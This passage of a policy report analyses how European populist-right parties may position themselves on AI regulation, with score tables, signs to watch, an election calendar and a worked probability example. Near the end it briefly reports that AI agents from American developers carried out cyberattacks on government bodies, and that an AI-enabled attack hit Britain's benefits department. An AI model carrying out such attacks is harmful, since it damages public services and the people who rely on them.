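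In the European Parliament, the three groups to the right of the centre-right would not have a majority even if they voted with the Greens and the Left. Together, the five groups had 286 of the 720 seats when the term began, 75 too few. They would have to win over most of the Socialists, who usually work with the centre.

A campaign about lost jobs might also damage the institutions that safety rules depend on. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) describes research by Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, who found that seeing AI as a replacement for workers made people think less of democracy and reduced their political engagement. Such voters may like the idea of limits on AI but have little faith in the officials who would enforce them.

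For people who want safety rules, this split would still have advantages over one in which the populist right opposed them. A new government would be less likely to repeal the rules if the main opposition parties wanted more limits rather than fewer. Pressure from both sides could also persuade the centre to offer a modest measure, such as legal powers for an existing testing institute, to avoid a harsher law. Labour accepted the Climate Change Act in 2006 for a similar reason, once opposing it would have left the party more isolated than supporting it.

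## Signs that would show which path a party is taking

The table below combines the position grid's entries for all nine parties. Scores run from 0 for no evidence to 3 for a politically risky act such as a vote or a law. A dash means the party has no entry.

| Party | Frontier models | General AI regulation | Big Tech and speech law | Data centres | AI and work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reform UK | Silent, 0 | Against, 2 | Against, 2 | Mixed, 1 | Silent, 0 |
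| AfD | For limits, 1 | Against, 3 | Against, 2 | Against, 2 | Silent, 0 |
| RN | Silent, 0 | Mixed, 3 | Against, 1 | Silent, 0 | Mixed, 1 |
| Fratelli d'Italia | Against, 2 | Mixed, 3 | Silent, 0 | Silent, 0 | For limits, 3 |
| Finns Party | – | For limits, 3 | – | – | – |
| Fidesz | – | Mixed, 3 | – | – | – |
| Law and Justice | – | Mixed, 3 | – | – | – |
| Sweden Democrats | – | Against, 3 | – | – | – |
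| ANO | – | Against, 2 | – | – | – |

General AI regulation is the only issue on which all four main parties have done more than make remarks. On frontier models, only Fratelli d'Italia has an official position, which its ministers took in 2023 alongside two centrist governments. The AfD has only asked questions, and Reform and RN have no known position.

The four main parties have seven "against" entries and only two "for limits", so moving to the deregulatory path would take less of a change than moving to the tech-sceptic one. But only one of the seven "against" entries concerns frontier models, and a party's general reputation is a poor guide to its position on them. The AfD is the most hostile to AI regulation overall, yet it has the only frontier-model entry for limits. The only one against limits belongs to Fratelli d'Italia, whose leader warns about AI most often.

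### Ten signs to watch for

The thresholds in this table are judgements, but each is high enough to exclude a stray remark.

| Points to | Sign | Threshold | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deregulatory path | Promise to abolish a safety institute or power | An official programme names the institution or power | Manifestos, congress resolutions |
| Deregulatory path | Front-bench vote against testing frontier models | Most of the party's MPs, including its leader or spokesperson, oppose a bill or clause mainly about testing or stopping models | Division lists, roll calls, committee reports |
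| Deregulatory path | Attempt to weaken the AI Act's frontier chapter | Most of the party's MEPs vote to delete a duty or make it voluntary | HowTheyVote.eu, which lists each member's vote |
| Tech-sceptic path | Party line against automation | An official text demands a tax, a quota or a ban for named jobs | Manifestos, parliamentary motions |
| Tech-sceptic path | Support for binding limits on AI developers | A front-bencher, or a quarter of the party's MPs, sponsors a bill or signs a letter | Bill papers, campaign groups' lists |
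| Tech-sceptic path | National campaign against data centres | The leadership backs a moratorium and blames the companies | Conference speeches, national motions |
| No fixed position | Nobody speaks for the party | Six months after a frontier-model bill appears, the party has not said how it will vote | Front-bench lists, debates |
| No fixed position | Leading figures contradict each other | Two take opposite sides on one grid question within six months, and the party corrects neither | Interviews, broadcast debates |
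| No fixed position | Split vote | Fewer than two-thirds of the party's members vote the same way on frontier models | Division lists, roll calls |
| Partisan issue, on either path | Widening gap between the party's voters and everyone else | The gap grows by at least 10 points and is still there in the next survey | Repeated polls with identical wording |

### What could mislead on the deregulatory path

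A promise to close Britain's AI Security Institute would be a clear sign of which path a party is taking, but vaguer promises are easy to misread. The AfD's demand to cut EU bureaucracy by 80% does not count as a clear sign, because it mentions neither the AI Act nor any power over frontier models.

Reform may not have a testing bill to vote on for some time. The British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). At the Labour Party conference in late September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese reported. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, partly because its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers,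 a lawyer at CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but has probably not committed a crime.

Reform's opposition to a future AI bill would be weak evidence of a deregulatory turn if its reason were that existing law is enough, because a Labour minister has made the same argument. A vote against Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill would also be weak evidence, because an MP could support compulsory testing and still find that bill excessive. According to Pinsent Masons, it would restrict work that could lead to superintelligence and create criminal offences with possible prison sentences.

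A group in the European Parliament can change its final vote without changing its opinion. The ECR Group described its March vote for the AI omnibus as support "with clear reservations", and in June most of its members abstained with much the same complaint. Votes on amendments are better evidence. The ECR tabled several amendments before the June vote, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*, but the Parliament never voted on them.

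It would matter more if the centre-right EPP helped to pass such an amendment. The EPP still votes with the parties to its right when it wants to. On 25 November 2026 that majority passed the Parliament's position on faster environmental impact assessments by 367 votes to 268, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*. If the same majority formed on the AI Act's frontier chapter, the rules themselves would be at risk, whatever the smaller parties' reasons for joining it.

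Parties in government also vote in the Council, where ministers from the member states adopt EU laws. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) is the official record of the vote on the AI omnibus, and similar documents will show how Italian and Czech ministers vote on any later change. But governments rarely oppose a law at that stage, after months of bargaining, so a vote in favour is weak evidence of a party's position.

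### What could mislead on the tech-sceptic path

A party can express sympathy for workers without opposing automation. Meloni's speeches about human dignity would not count as a party line against automation, nor would Le Pen's promise not to force out civil servants. A party that demands protection for truck drivers might mean protection from foreign drivers rather than from software.

Sobel has made it easier for a nationalist to support limits on developers. When he introduced his bill, he told MPs "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the EU, and said a truly sovereign Britain could not allow superintelligence to be developed. He told Sky News, in a report republished by Radio Royal, that about 50 of his colleagues backed the bill by early September. Reform had about eight MPs in the spring, so two backbenchers acting for personal reasons could meet the threshold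 of a quarter of a party's MPs. A front-bencher's signature would be better evidence.

The threshold requires a national campaign in which the party blames the companies. A council's refusal of a data centre is only local, and even a national moratorium might be about farmland or electricity bills.

### What could mislead about having no fixed position

A party's silence means little until it has to take a position, so the six months start only when a bill appears. Burnham has given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table, so opposition parties have a post to shadow. Appointing a spokesperson would not show which path a party was taking, but that person's first few statements might.

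Contradictory statements count as a sign only when they come from people who can speak for the party. Two RN deputies, Aurélien Lopez-Liguori and Édouard Jordan, disagree about American technology, but neither leads the party. The same disagreement between Le Pen and Bardella would count.

All the AfD MEPs who took part in the June vote on the omnibus abstained. Their group had a reason for this, and a united abstention does not count as a split vote. British parties sometimes let their MPs vote as they like on matters of conscience. A free vote on superintelligence would show that the party's leadership preferred not to take a position.

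### Reading the polls

Some difference between parties' voters is normal. NatCen cites research that found a small but statistically significant link between people's politics and their views on regulating self-driving cars and AI assistants. The six-point gap between left and right in NatCen's own survey is a reasonable baseline, and a wider gap in later surveys would be a sign that the issue is becoming partisan.

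In a survey of 2,000 people with only 400 Reform voters, chance alone could change the gap between those voters and everyone else by up to about eight points from one survey to the next. This is why the threshold is 10 points and a second survey is needed to confirm the result.

A gap can also widen without anyone changing their mind about AI. Reform has lost voters to Labour this year. If those who left were the ones who most wanted AI laws, Reform's remaining voters would be more hostile to regulation on average than its voters were before. A survey that follows the same people over time shows whether they changed their views or only their party.

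### Calendar

Governments in Italy, Spain and Poland could all fall early, so the dates for those elections are the latest possible or the normal ones.

| Date | Event | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2026 | Saxony-Anhalt's parliament votes on an AfD premier | If Ulrich Siegmund wins, how the state supervises its own use of AI |
| 9 December 2026 | Britain publishes its National Cyber Action Plan | Whom Reform blames for AI-enabled attacks |
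| 18 April 2027 | Finnish parliamentary election | The Finns Party's programme |
| 18 April and 2 May 2027 | French presidential election | Whether Le Pen's exemption from the AI Act would cover testing |
| 6 May 2027 | Local elections in much of Britain | Whether Reform wins more councils that decide planning applications |
| By August 2027 | Spanish general election | The manifesto of Vox, Spain's main populist-right party |
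| October or November 2027 | Polish parliamentary election | Whether Law and Justice campaigns at home against the AI Act |
| November 2027 | G20 summit in Manchester | Farage's response to any agreement on AI |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's delayed duties on recruitment and credit software begin | Demands for another delay |
| By the end of 2027 | Italian general election | Whether Fratelli d'Italia's programme puts limits on AI developers |
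| 2029 | German federal election and European Parliament elections | The AfD's programme, and the size of the groups to the right of the EPP |
| By 2 August 2029 | The Commission reviews the AI Act | Proposals to change the frontier chapter |
| By August 2029 | British general election | Reform's plans for the AI Security Institute |

The G20 summit is the most likely occasion for a clash over frontier models in Britain, but one could happen sooner. Barker (2026) suggests in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

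Several decisions have no fixed date. British MPs may vote on Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let ministers shut down an AI system in an emergency. The French National Assembly has yet to decide on the copyright bill that would help authors act against AI developers. Italy's government may still create its criminal offence for neglecting AI safety measures. The European Parliament has no known plans to vote on the frontier chapter.

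### An illustrative calculation

Some signs should change an observer's mind much more than others. The calculation here illustrates the difference with invented numbers.

An observer starts by giving each of the three possibilities a probability of one third. The party's front bench then votes against a bill to test frontier models. The observer thinks such a vote had a 0.4 chance if the party was on the deregulatory path and a 0.1 chance under each of the other two possibilities. Because the starting probabilities were equal, the new probability of the deregulatory path is 0.4 divided by 0.6, the sum of the three chances, or about 67%.

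Next, a council run by the party refuses a data centre. Councils refuse large buildings for many reasons, so the chances of a refusal under the three paths are close together, at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Multiplying each path's current probability by its chance of a refusal, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, lowers the probability of the deregulatory path only to 63%.

| | Deregulatory path | Tech-sceptic path | No fixed position |
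|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of the vote against testing | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability after the vote | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Chance of the council's refusal | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Probability after the refusal | 63% | 21% | 16% |

The result depends heavily on the two figures of 0.1, which would be far too low for a party that opposes almost everything the government proposes. If the chances were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the same vote would raise the probability of the deregulatory path from 33% to only 39%. A Reform vote against a Labour bill would probably be closer to this second case.

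Another easy mistake is to count one decision twice. Suppose the party's spokesperson announces its vote in the morning and its MPs cast it in the evening. The evening vote adds no new information, but an observer who treated the two events as separate signs, each with chances of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, would reach 89% instead of 67%.

### How an incident or job losses could change a position

Most of these signs take months or years to appear, but a serious AI incident or a wave of redundancies could force a leader to choose within days.

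Britain had a mild example on 26 November 2026, when a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions. The department took its online services down but kept paying pensions and benefits. Burnham told MPs that AI had enabled the attack. Downing Street said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested this, and nobody explained whether AI had assisted human hackers or acted alone (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Two days after Burnham's statement, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of further attacks.

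An opposition politician could blame such an attack on foreign hackers, on badly protected government computers or on the companies that build the models. Only blaming the companies leads towards rules for frontier models, and that is the hardest case to make while the facts are unclear. Breese also describes reports this autumn that AI agents from American developers had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The grid contains no reactions to any of these incidents. To change a party's position, an incident would probably need an obvious AI cause, many victims among ordinary voters and a company to blame.

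Large job losses would be easier for voters to understand. In September Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, warned that AI could destroy jobs faster than the economy created new ones, according to International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026). He said this would reduce tax revenue, raise welfare costs and perhaps cause a "populist backlash". Reform would be well placed to benefit. Diffusion found that more than a third of voters in Britain's most marginal seats supported the party, though the sample from those seats must have been small.

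The kind of event matters as much as its size. Redundancies would favour the tech-sceptic path, because a party could defend workers against foreign companies. If a regulator withdrew a model that millions of people relied on, the deregulatory path would be more tempting.

Populist-right parties have reversed themselves quickly before. The Sweden Democrats had long opposed joining NATO. In April 2022, less than two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, their leader, Jimmie Åkesson, said he wanted the party to support membership if Finland joined. Voters' fear of Russia had made opposing membership a political liability, and the party has kept its new position since.

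A party's first reaction to a crisis may not last. In March 2020 the AfD accused the German government of acting too slowly against Covid-19, but within a few months, once people were living with the restrictions, it was campaigning against them. A party could likewise demand an emergency shutdown after an AI disaster, then attack the regulator when the shutdown began to cost people money. Remarks from the first weeks after an incident should therefore score no more than 1, and a check three months later can show whether the party has put them into a motion or a vote.

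A party can reverse its position without a crisis. Bunn (2026) reported in *Nigel Farage drops Reform UK pledge to nationalise water and energy companies* that in March 2026 Reform dropped its 2024 pledge to put half of each water and energy company into public ownership. Farage had defended the cost of the pledge months earlier. The party said its whole 2024 manifesto no longer applied, although it still wanted to nationalise British Steel. A source close to the party attributed the change to Robert Jenrick, its new Treasury spokesman, who preferred a smaller state. One appointment could change Reform's position just as easily on a subject as unsettled as AI.
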